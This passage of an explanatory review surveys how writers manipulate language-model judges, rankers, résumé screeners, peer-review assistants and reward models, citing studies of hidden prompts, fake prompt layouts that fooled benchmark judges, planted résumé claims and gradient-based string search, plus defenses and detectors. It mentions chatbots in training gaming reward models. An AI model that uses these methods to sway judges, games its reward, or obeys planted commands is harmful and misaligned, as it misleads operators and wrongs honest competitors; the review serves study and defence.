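# Text optimized to win the judgments of language models

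## How texts compete for a language model's choice

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly choose between texts that others have written. A recruiter uses one to sort applications, a shop to rank its products for a query, and an AI laboratory to score a newer model's answers during training. The winning text earns an interview, a sale or a higher score, which creates an incentive to tailor text to the model. Web publishers have tailored their pages to search engines for decades.

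A *judging model* is any language model whose score or choice decides between texts. A *candidate text* is a text it judges, and the *writer* is the person, company or model that produces that text and gains if it wins. The *operator* runs the judging model and bears the consequences of its choices.

### Five settings

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling outside programs, known as tools. Say a user asks whether it will rain tomorrow and the agent can choose from five weather services. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ToolTweak* that the choice depends almost entirely on each tool's name, description and list of inputs. The agent has not tried the services, and the vendors wrote the names and descriptions. In tests on groups of five comparable tools, the average tool got about 20% of the calls, as expected by chance. Rewriting a tool's name and description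 raised its share to about 81% on the most susceptible model.

Grading is the second setting, and a model prompted to grade or compare answers is called an *LLM judge*. In a study led from the University of Cambridge, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology essays that students at three British universities had submitted for real assessments. *AI in University Assessment*, the study's report from ai@cam, found that the models agreed with human markers on the degree band 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. ThePrint reported that the models tended to give higher marks to longer essays with more complex vocabulary and sentences. Students who know this could write that way to try to raise their marks.

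Competition looks similar when language models screen résumés from job applicants. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rank ten résumés for one IT support post. In one experiment, all ten candidates had five years of experience. Adding one sentence of praise to a résumé, with no new qualification, raised it by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. About 1% contained text hidden from human readers and apparently meant for the screening software.

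*Rankers* are judging models that order products, pages or passages for a query. For example, when someone searches for a blender, the ranker receives ten product descriptions and returns them in order of preference. Sellers edit their descriptions to rank higher. This practice is called *generative engine optimization* (GEO), a term Aggarwal and colleagues introduced for model-driven search. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 GEO methods on 729 products and pages, each time changing one description and leaving its competitors unchanged.

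In the last setting, the writer can be a chatbot in training instead of a person. A *reward model* is a model trained on preferences to score responses. The chatbot answers a question about a dripping tap several times, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The chatbot has no stake in the ordinary sense, but training has much the same effect because it pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well.

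### Score and quality

Let *c* be the request plus everything the operator adds to it, such as instructions and marking criteria, and let *x* be the candidate text. The judging model returns a score *s(c, x)*, or a ranking or choice that can be treated as if it came from scores. The writer controls only *x*. The operator cares about the quality *q(c, x)*, such as whether the tool answers the question or whether the applicant can do the job, but uses *s* because measuring *q* takes more work. Somebody would have to run the tool or hold the interview.

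Changing *c* alone can change the marks, so a careful experiment has to control it. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) varied *c* while models marked university physics work. They gave the models no solution, the correct solution, a false solution, or example answers as anchors.

The line between *c* and a candidate text *x* can be unclear in practice. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the input a model receives when it picks a tool as a single string that joins the opening instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the closing instructions. Only wording and layout separate the operator's text from the vendors' text, so a candidate text can include sentences that look like part of *c*. Putting commands to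 the judging model inside a candidate text is called *instruction injection*, and planting keywords or claims without any command is called *data injection*. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) includes a résumé attack that targets *c* with hidden text that contradicts the job's stated requirements but leaves the applicant's own qualifications unchanged.

Most writers also have to win repeatedly, on requests they have not seen. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) gives the example of a database task that can reach an agent as a request for all users created this month or for users added in the past 30 days. The writer therefore needs one *x* that maximizes the average of *s(c₁, x)*, *s(c₂, x)* and so on. Sneh and colleagues state the vendor's goal in this form, as the probability of a call to the vendor's tool, summed over a set of user queries. They contrast this goal with that of a jailbreak,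 a prompt that gets a chatbot past its safety rules and only has to work once.

The notation also gives a simple test for failure. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) groups search retrievers, rerankers and reward models together because each gives a text a score that operators use to choose. Such a model fails when it scores a worse text above a better one, such as an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or a response that people rejected above the one they chose. The test doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as harmful. In this scheme, a model in training is in the same position as a spammer, because both try changes in *x* against a scorer with weaknesses.

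All this assumes that somebody can observe *q*, and studies differ widely in whether and how they measure it. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, have probably the most direct measure. They ran 360 questions through each of ten tools from an online store, all advertised as sources of Amazon data, before any agent chose between them. The best tool could answer 92% of the questions, and four could answer none. A buyer picking at random would have succeeded 28% of the time. Baxi and colleagues defined *q* as years of experience and kept the rest of the résumé identical. The Cambridge study used human examiners' marks. Nimase and colleagues measured only movement in the rankings, so their results show how far a text can climb but not whether its quality justified the rise.

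### One text, a pair or a list

A judging model can take texts one at a time, in pairs or in longer lists. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) classifies judges by how many texts they take at once. The output varies with this number and can be a score for each text, a full ranking or just the winner.

The judging format determines whether a text's result depends on its competitors. An essay marker that grades one essay at a time gives it the same mark whatever the other students hand in. In a ranked list, the result also depends on the other texts, so the score should strictly be written *s(c, x; rivals)*. If one résumé in a pool of ten moves up, another moves down, even if no reader thinks less of the second candidate than before. The smallest such list is a pair. People usually collect the data for reward models in pairs, each with a chosen and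 a rejected response to the same prompt, but the trained models score responses one at a time.

Language models favor some positions in a list over others, so a text may win because it came first. A study that doesn't shuffle the list can mistake this effect for persuasive writing. Nimase and colleagues shuffled every list into ten random orders and took the median rank, and Baxi and colleagues reshuffled the résumés in every round.

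Some systems use two formats in a row. When a tool library is too large to fit into one prompt, a retriever first turns the request and each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and keeps the *k* descriptions closest to the request. The language model then picks from that shortlist. A vendor's description must therefore be close enough to the request to make the shortlist, and the model must then prefer it to the others there. Shi and colleagues split the description in two and optimized one part for each stage.

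Studies report results in different units. *GEO-BENCH* divides the number of places gained by the largest possible gain, so 1 means a move from last to first and 0 means no move. Other results are given as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that meet some criterion, but the criterion varies. Baxi and colleagues count any rise in rank as a success, whereas Tamber and colleagues, in their tests of edited passages, require an irrelevant passage to reach first place, so a rate of 80% means something very different under each rule.

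### What the writer can see

Researchers sort writers by their access to the judging model. A *white-box* writer has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and can calculate how changing any word would affect the score. This is possible only if the weights are public or stolen. A *black-box* writer can only submit texts and see the model's output. A *no-box* writer doesn't have the weights and can't submit texts to the model.

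Job applicants are ordinarily in the no-box position. They may know that software reads résumés, but they cannot see or query it. Shi and colleagues give the fullest account of what such a writer lacks: the other tools in the library, the size of the shortlist, the users' requests, the weights, and any way to query the retriever or the model. The writer therefore has to build a stand-in by collecting similar public tools, making up requests, and using another language model as the judge. The writer improves the text against this stand-in and hopes it will also work on the real system. *Spoofing the Toolbox* assumes the same kind of attacker.

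Real access often falls between these labels. The vendor in *ToolTweak* does not know which model the agents run on, but sees every rival description, how often agents call each tool, and a sample of user queries. Tang and colleagues gave less information to their sellers, which were language models. These sellers saw the current descriptions and how many times each tool had been chosen in the last round, but not the queries. The white-box attackers in *GEO-BENCH* have the ranker's weights but do not know the prompt that the shop wraps around the products. The chatbot in training sees no weights, but it has an unusual advantage because the procedure that updates it gets a score for every answer it tries, for as long as training lasts.

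### Manipulation and honest improvement

Here, *manipulation* means replacing a text *x* with a version *x′* that gets a higher score *s* without any gain in *q*, the quality that the operator wants the score to measure. The definition doesn't depend on the writer's intent or on whether the text is true, so a sentence of praise in a résumé can count even if it is sincere. The text also doesn't need to contain a command. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) studies changes that sway an agent's choice among several plausible candidates without instructing it to choose any of them.

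The definition is easy to apply to Baxi and colleagues' résumés, because the experiment held experience fixed and the added sentence contained no qualification. It is harder to apply to added statistics. One of the rewriting styles in *GEO-BENCH* adds figures to a product description, and this raised the product on all four language-model rankers, by between half a place and one and a third places in a list of ten. If the figures are true and a buyer would want them, the description has improved and the higher rank is deserved. If they are invented or irrelevant, the product has moved up without any benefit to the buyer, and a reader can't tell from the rank gain alone which of these happened.

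Nimase and colleagues have two further pieces of evidence on this, but neither settles it. They scored the same texts with an encoder-based ranker, which compares each product with the query separately, and found that the added statistics slightly lowered the product's ranking. The gain therefore depends on the kind of ranker, which is a little suspicious, but as they note, the encoder-based ranker doesn't measure what people want. They also asked another language model whether each description contained material meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. At a threshold where it flagged 6% of the original descriptions, it flagged 74% of those with added statistics. That is another model's opinion about the purpose of the text, whereas the definition concerns its effect, and nobody asked any buyers.

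Another difficulty concerns what *q* belongs to. An essay is the thing under judgment, and a better essay is simply a better candidate. A tool description only reports on something else. No rewording makes the tool itself work better, so on a strict reading every edit that wins more calls is manipulation, including one that adds a true and useful feature the vendor had forgotten to mention. That can't be right. It seems more sensible to ask what a judging model would decide if it knew everything relevant about the tool. An edit that brings the score closer to that decision is an improvement, and an edit that pushes the score above it is manipulation. (A good tool that boasts its way up to the place it deserved anyway remains an awkward case.)

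Tang and colleagues come close to putting this into practice. They list the data fields that a description claims and compare the list with two others. The first contains the fields in the output record that the seller saw, and the number of claims beyond it measures dishonesty. The second contains the fields that the tool returned for at least half of the test products, and the number of claims beyond it measures inaccuracy, whatever the seller knew. Claims that pass both comparisons are plain information. All the seller models got the same instruction, which was to be selected more often and didn't mention exaggeration or honesty. Under four of the five models, the final descriptions contained on average at most 0.8 claims that went against the seller's own evidence. Under the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 on the Amazon tools. The method doesn't count vague boasts that name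 no field, such as a promise of "all product data".

Outside such experiments, an attack will often be hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, because both use the same method. Sneh and colleagues compare their attack to A/B testing, the common commercial practice of trying two versions and keeping the one that sells better.

### Choosing the luckiest of 25 versions

A writer can manipulate a score without writing anything false or boastful, by producing many versions of a text and submitting the one the judging model scores highest. Suppose there are 25 equally good versions, and the model scores each with an independent error that is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of 25 standard normal draws is on average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the highest-scoring version adds about 1 point to the score without improving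 the text. A rival who submitted a single version that was a full point better would have about an even chance of losing. These figures follow from the assumptions and were not measured on a real judge.

The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from 0.58 points with 5 versions to 1.25 with 100 and 1.62 with 1,000. A writer with access to the model can see which direction the errors tend to go, and will do better than one who draws versions at random.

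If the versions also differ in quality, some of the gain is real. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points too, the best-scoring of 25 versions scores about 1.4 points above the average, and on average half of that gain comes from better text. This is why optimizing against an imperfect score can work well for a while. How much of the gain is real depends on how widely quality varies compared with the errors. Once a writer has made every honest improvement, the remaining differences in score are mostly errors.

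This calculation doesn't account for whether the error repeats when the model rereads the same text. If the model makes a new error at each reading, the operator can have it score the winner again, and the extra point will most likely disappear. Rescoring doesn't help if the wording causes the error, which seems closer to what happened with the Cambridge essays. The journalist 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the models gave the same essay almost the same mark at different times. A writer who found a version that the model overrated could therefore expect to keep the extra marks, at least until the operator changed the model or the prompt.

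### Three tests for a single phenomenon

Tamber and colleagues argue for studying several kinds of scoring model together. The shared notation makes that convenient, but it doesn't show that the five settings have the same weakness. The notation could also describe a wine critic who scores bottles and a producer who submits the luckiest of 25. Three tests could provide more evidence of whether the settings share a weakness.

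Researchers can test whether the same text wins in several settings. For example, a sentence that improved a résumé's chances could be added, with its nouns changed, to a product description or an exam answer. If it helped there too, that would suggest the effect comes from language models themselves, since the settings have little else in common. Whole texts rarely make sense outside their own setting, so in practice this test works only for added sentences and strings.

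One test is whether the same method works on different judging models, even if it has to produce a new text each time. *ToolTweak* adapts a search procedure that other researchers built for jailbreaks, and the most effective attack in *GEO-BENCH* also began as a jailbreak method. Passing this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because trial and error will raise almost any score that the writer can observe, as the 25 versions show, and the same search may succeed on two models because of entirely different faults.

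One way to test whether rankers and reward models share a fault is to see whether the same defense helps both. A candidate defense is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a model on manipulated examples until these no longer raise its score. If training against one kind of manipulation protected both, a common cause would be the natural explanation. This test only works if the defense changes the judging model itself. Running every tool before choosing one, or interviewing every applicant, makes an operator safer whether or not the models share a fault, so the added safety isn't evidence of a common cause.

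## Commands and false credentials in the text

The most direct way to get a judging model to choose a text is to tell it to. Job applicants and academic authors have tried this by hiding commands in their documents. Such commands can work because of how a language model receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. An LLM judge's verdict is one such next token. When an operator asks which of two answers is better, the prompt is a single string, as in tool selection. It contains opening instructions *c₁*, the answers *x* and *y*, and a closing instruction *c₂* that asks for the letter A or B. The model calculates *P*(A | *c₁*, *x*, *y*, *c₂*) and the same for B, and the more probable letter is the verdict. Every part of the prompt affects these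 probabilities, and only training makes the model tend to obey *c₁* and merely assess *x*.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and badly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command in advance and passing the form's contents separately, because a database engine handles commands and data differently. A language model makes no such distinction internally. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an order to approve it. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for databases, and David C advises operators to limit the damage a fooled model can do.

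Chat models receive their input with role tags, which label each stretch of text as the operator's instructions, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool. Developers have tried to create a boundary between these roles by training models to give some more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

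The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's message, so the style of the text outweighed its label. The classifier's measure of role confusion also predicted the agent's behavior. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data by planting commands in what it read, the success rate was 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% where it found the most.

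Those experiments tested chatbots and agents, so applying their results to judges requires a small extrapolation. Judges may be even more exposed, because some operators put their instructions and the candidate texts in a single message, inside one tag.

### Commands and claims, hidden or visible

Unlike instruction injection, data injection doesn't rely on the weak boundary between instructions and data in the prompt, so even a perfect method of separating them wouldn't prevent it. If a résumé contains a false list of programming languages, a model that weighs the evidence exactly as the operator asked will still reach the wrong verdict.

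A writer can hide planted text by setting it in white on a white page, shrinking it to one point, moving it beyond the edge of the page or putting it in a layer of a PDF file that doesn't display. Software that extracts text for a language model usually picks up the hidden words along with everything else but drops their color and size, so the model has no sign that a person couldn't see them. Hiding the words keeps them from human readers, such as a recruiter who would query an invented degree, but doesn't make them more persuasive to the model.

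Some planted text falls between a command and a claim. Zhang and colleagues found hidden notes in real résumés stating that the applicant had already been approved for the next stage. Such a note is phrased as a statement of fact, but they count it as instruction injection because it concerns the screening process rather than the applicant and works only if the model treats it as coming from the operator. Distinguishing text about the candidate from text about the task may be more useful than distinguishing claims from commands.

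### A constant answer that won benchmarks

A bare command can fail completely. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this on three public benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge to compare or score chatbots. A high ranking helped developers promote new models. The researchers entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. Its answers are worthless by design, so any win must come from manipulating the judge.

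The researchers could query the judge but assumed that the benchmark's questions were secret. They first tried to persuade the judge with answers that stayed the same for every question. One contained an order to pick it, and others contained praise for their own structure or claims to meet every criterion. The examples printed in the paper won between 0% and 0.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model.

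The next version imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. AlpacaEval's prompt presents the question and the two answers as a form, with headings and brackets. The constant answer closed the brackets around its own slot, then added a fake form containing a question that asked for nothing and two empty answers. A judge that mistook the fake form for the real one would compare those two empty answers instead, and GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two equal answers. The researchers arranged the labels so that this tendency benefited the null model whichever order the real answers came in. Finally, they added a prefix of near-gibberish, which they found by automated search on a different, public set of questions.

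| Benchmark | Questions | Imitated layout | Layout and searched prefix | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 805 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 500 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 80 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figures are "length-controlled", meaning they are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. This helped the null model because its answer was short. Without the adjustment, the imitated layout won 59.5% of comparisons and the full version won 76.9%.

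The layout trick's success depended heavily on the judge. The imitated layout alone won 2.9% of comparisons when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was the judge and 0.4% when the 70-billion-parameter one was. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models are harder to misdirect because they follow instructions less well than GPT-4. That's plausible, but the larger Llama model follows instructions better than the smaller one and still gave the null model fewer wins, though its probabilities did move towards the null model in one of the two orders. With a prefix found by search, both Llama judges chose the null model about 95% of the time.

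These win rates are dated, since the judge was a GPT-4 version from November 2023, but the design fault is more general. The operator gave each candidate text a slot in a structured document, and nothing stopped a writer from adding more structure. Keeping the exact form of the prompt secret was not enough to prevent this. When the researchers searched for a prefix using only paraphrased versions of the prompt, the result still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt, with the smaller Llama model as judge.

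### Hidden prompts in papers under review

A command attached to a genuine piece of work can succeed more easily than a null model, which has to beat a real answer with no useful content of its own. The command only has to sway a judgment that could reasonably have gone either way. Academic peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication, provides such cases. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot, with or without permission.

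Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden prompts in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv, with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The prompts were in white text or extremely small type, and most of the papers were in computer science, according to The Japan Times. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reported a new search that found 18 such papers. The prompts in ten of them asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including the trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number could be much higher, because an author can hide a prompt in the version sent for review and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

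One author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who used a language model against the rules. Lin doesn't accept this, because a trap only has to leave a recognizable trace in the review, whereas following any of these prompts would have benefited the author.

The organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, set a trap by hiding instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The instructions led a reviewer's language model to leave telltale signs in the review (Library Learning Space, 2026). The conference's chairs announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that they had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers had violated the policies. This is good evidence that chatbots in everyday use still followed hidden instructions in early 2026, at least when the instructions were harmless.

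It is doubtful that the prompts of 2025 won anyone a better review. Collu and colleagues, in *Publish to Perish* (2025), had a language model review two of the affected papers. It listed weaknesses in both despite the hidden request. Its average ratings of 8.7 and 8 are little evidence that the prompts worked, because it also rated the papers very highly without them. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for critical comments. Both tests were small and informal.

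In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 12 models and 898 papers from three past conferences. They put one hidden command at the start of each otherwise unchanged paper. An altered font made the command look like a harmless notice to human readers. For each model, they analyzed only the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the command. With the command, Gemini 3 Flash raised its score for 73% to 74% of these papers, depending on the conference, and scored 63% to 69% of them at 8 or above. GPT-5.4 raised its score for 7% to 13%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 9% to 13%.

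The effect of a hidden command varies more with the model's developer than with its release date. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, gave higher scores to at least 74% of its low-scoring papers at every conference, while GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, never did so for more than about 20%. The same command in the same place led GPT-4o mini to raise its scores for 96% of its low-scoring papers from one conference and 26% of those from another. In a test on one conference's papers, moving the command to the end of the paper increased Gemini 3 Flash's rate to 91%. Changing the command's wording made the largest difference. A general success rate for hidden commands is therefore not very informative.

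### Four kinds of planted text in résumés

The résumé experiment in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* compares commands with false claims on the same documents. The researchers collected 1,000 LinkedIn profiles and 1,000 job postings, matched them by content similarity, and drew 150 job-candidate pairs. A model labeled each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match for the job. An attack succeeded if the label rose by at least one step.

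They planted four kinds of content in résumés: a command to treat the candidate as a strong match, a list of keywords from the job posting, an invented previous job with all the right skills, and a notice that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. The notice also contained commands, so it mixes instruction and data injection. They tested each kind in four positions: the beginning of the "About" section, the end of that section, fields such as the candidate's name or location, and the end of the résumé. The table shows success rates averaged over the four positions, for seven of the twelve model settings.

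| Model | Command | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 32.5% | 22.5% | 46.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 23.3% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
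| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |

The notice about relaxed requirements worked best in nine of the twelve settings. It may succeed because the model can read the résumé correctly and still compare it with the wrong job. Keywords worked worst in ten settings, and some of their successes may be noise. The models ran at their default temperature, which controls randomness, so a label can change between two readings of the same unaltered résumé.

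With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 mini raised the label almost every time for almost any planted text, wherever it was placed. The researchers suspect the cause is OpenAI's safety training for the GPT-5 models, which rewards a helpful answer over a refusal. But with high reasoning, the same model was among the more resistant models, so the amount of reasoning explains the result better than the training does.

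The most dangerous position varied by setting. In the paper's figures, the name and location fields gave the highest success rate in six settings, the end of the résumé in four, and the beginning of the "About" section in two. The paper's text is inconsistent, with the name and location fields described as the most dangerous position in one place and the end of the résumé in another.

Three annotators with hiring experience labeled 61 of the pairs and agreed unanimously on only 20, of which 19 were "no match". The models also labeled those 19 pairs "no match" 94.7% of the time when the résumé was unaltered, but only 57.6% of the time when it contained planted text. The sample is small, but this is the experiment's most direct evidence that planted text raises the labels of candidates whom a careful reader would reject.

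The researchers also tried two defenses. One added a rule to the prompt telling the model to reject any candidate who tries to cheat. The other, FIDS (foreign instruction detection through separation), fine-tuned the model on 10,000 general examples, with unrelated instructions inserted into the data, so that it learned to point out instructions that didn't belong.

| Defense | Command | Keywords | Invented job | Relaxed requirements | Unaltered candidates accepted |
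|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 16.3% | 41.1% | 80.9% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 18.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 80.7% | 33.7% |
| FIDS | 16.0% | 12.3% | 24.5% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Both | 9.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% |

The rule had no real effect on the most successful attack. FIDS helped there, as one would expect from training against misplaced instructions, and helped least against keywords, which contain no instructions. Its effect on invented jobs is harder to explain that way. Both defenses made the model reject more ordinary candidates, and a judge that is stricter with everyone will also let fewer manipulated résumés through. Together, they cut acceptances of unaltered candidates by more than 40%, a loss few employers would tolerate.

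### Hidden text in 196,682 real résumés

Experimenters may plant text that looks nothing like what applicants use. Zhang and colleagues had access to two collections of anonymized résumés from hireEZ. One contained 83,277 résumés, dated from July 2024 to November 2025, from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other contained 113,405 résumés, going back to July 2019, from several employers' applicant-tracking systems.

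To find planted text, they looked for words that software can extract from a résumé but a person can't see on the page. Their first detector has two stages. In the first, a set of rules flags text that is smaller than about four points, nearly the same color as its background, or almost invisible when the page is drawn. About 2% of résumés reach the second stage, where a language model reads only the flagged excerpts and classifies each as deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. Their second detector uses a model that can read images to compare the drawn pages with the extracted text and list any words that appear only in the extracted text.

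Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés from the first collection. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as hidden manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and language model only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks, the researchers estimated that 86.1% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with 92.7% for the image comparison. The rule-based detector's false alarms were typically decorative text and watermark fragments, while the image comparison typically flagged visible text that the model had wrongly reported as missing from the page. The image comparison took about 25 seconds and cost just over one cent per résumé. The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent, so they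 used it for the full count.

It flagged 2,030 résumés, 993 in the first collection (1.19%) and 1,037 in the second (0.91%). They describe the overall rate of about 1% as a conservative lower bound, but if the precision of 86% holds throughout, some 280 of the flags are false alarms and the confirmed rate is nearer 0.9%. The real rate could also be well above 1%. A hand check found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of up to about 3% among unflagged résumés. That would mean around 1,800 missed cases, compared with roughly 720 genuine ones that the two detectors caught.

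In the older collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the newer collection also declined, from around 1.5% to 1.0%, although the estimated number of such résumés in that product still grew because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection encouraged applicants in 2024 and that fear of getting caught later put them off, but they could not test either idea.

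Commands were only a small part of what applicants hid. Data injection accounted for 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 95.7% in the older one. The injected data was most often a list of skills, and sometimes invented experience, certificates or requirements copied from the job posting. About 60% of the commands combined several techniques, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions followed by a recommendation to hire, and about 28% were simple requests. The researchers found none of the optimized strings common in academic work on such attacks. Hidden text appeared across industries and levels of experience, with mostly small differences between groups.

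General-purpose detectors failed because most of the manipulation was data injection. Zhang and colleagues tried three detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden manipulation. PromptGuard found 5 of the 100 and PromptArmor found 7. Both look for suspicious commands, but a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other part of a résumé. DataSentinel found 87, but under 1% of its flags were correct, which means it flagged nearly every résumé. The comparison is a little unfair, since both of the researchers' own detectors had already caught all 100 positive cases. It still shows that a detector limited to the extracted text lacks the relevant information, which is that the words are invisible on the page.

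### Keywords older than the language models

Zhang and colleagues present their figures as a measurement of prompt injection in LLM-based résumé screening, but much of the hidden text may not have been aimed at language models. In 2019, when few if any employers could have been using language models to screen résumés, the rate of hidden text was already in the range where it stayed until the end of 2023. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those applicants were probably trying to fool conventional software that searched for keywords. Applicants who hid lists of skills in 2025 may have been targeting the same software, and it's impossible to tell from the lists alone.

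Unlike hidden keywords, commands make sense only if the writer expects a language model to read them. They appear in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 4.3% in the older one, which works out to about 140 cases, or roughly one résumé in 1,400. That is a better estimate of how many applicants were certainly addressing a language model, though it leaves out anyone who hid keywords for the same purpose. The higher share in the newer collection could reflect growth, as the researchers suggest, but the collections also came from different sources.

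Hidden keywords are popular, but in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* they were the least effective kind of planted text on most models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may do better in practice, because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education and then filter by keyword, and a command can get lost at that stage. If so, hidden keywords may work mainly on the older parts of a screening system. The hireEZ records didn't include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test the attacks on working systems because this could have harmed real applicants.

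## Winning strings found by automated search

An automated search found the near-gibberish prefix that helped Zheng and colleagues' null model win benchmarks. Such a search starts with a string, changes it slightly, checks whether the judging model's response has moved in the right direction, and repeats this many times. A chatbot in training may also find winning strings by trial and error, but this kind of search is deliberate. Someone who has the judging model's weights can calculate which changes look promising, while others can ask a second language model for suggestions.

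### Choosing the next token to change

Suppose a writer has the judge model's weights and wants to add 20 tokens to a candidate text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions. Changing one token of an existing 20-token string still leaves 640,000 options, and running the model on all of them at every step of the search would take far too long.

The search therefore needs a cheap estimate. Let *z* be the added string and *y* the output the writer wants, such as a sentence naming the writer's answer as the best. The loss is

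*L(z) = −log P(y | c, x, z)*

so a lower loss means that the model is more likely to produce *y*. For the calculation, the token at each position becomes a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token. The loss varies smoothly with these numbers, so the writer can calculate its slope with respect to each of them. Let *gⱼ(v)* be the slope for token *v* at position *j*. Replacing the present token *u* with *v* changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which gives the linear approximation

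*L(z′) ≈ L(z) + gⱼ(v) − gⱼ(u)*

If the slope is 0.2 for the current token and −1.1 for the candidate, the estimated change in the loss is −1.3. The full set of slopes is called the gradient. One backward pass through the model, the same calculation developers use in training, gives estimates for all 640,000 swaps.

The estimates are rough, because a slope describes tiny changes and swapping a whole token is a large one. The search uses them only to draw up a shortlist:

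1. Calculate the slopes at every position of the string.
2. For each position, list the *K* tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Pick a random batch of these swaps and run the model on each resulting string to get its true loss.
4. Keep the string with the lowest true loss and start again.

Zou and colleagues developed this procedure, known as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), for jailbreaks. It works for any output *y*, so other researchers could use it against judges and rankers by changing the target output. It does not reward readable text, so the results usually look like a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code.

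### Making a judge name one answer

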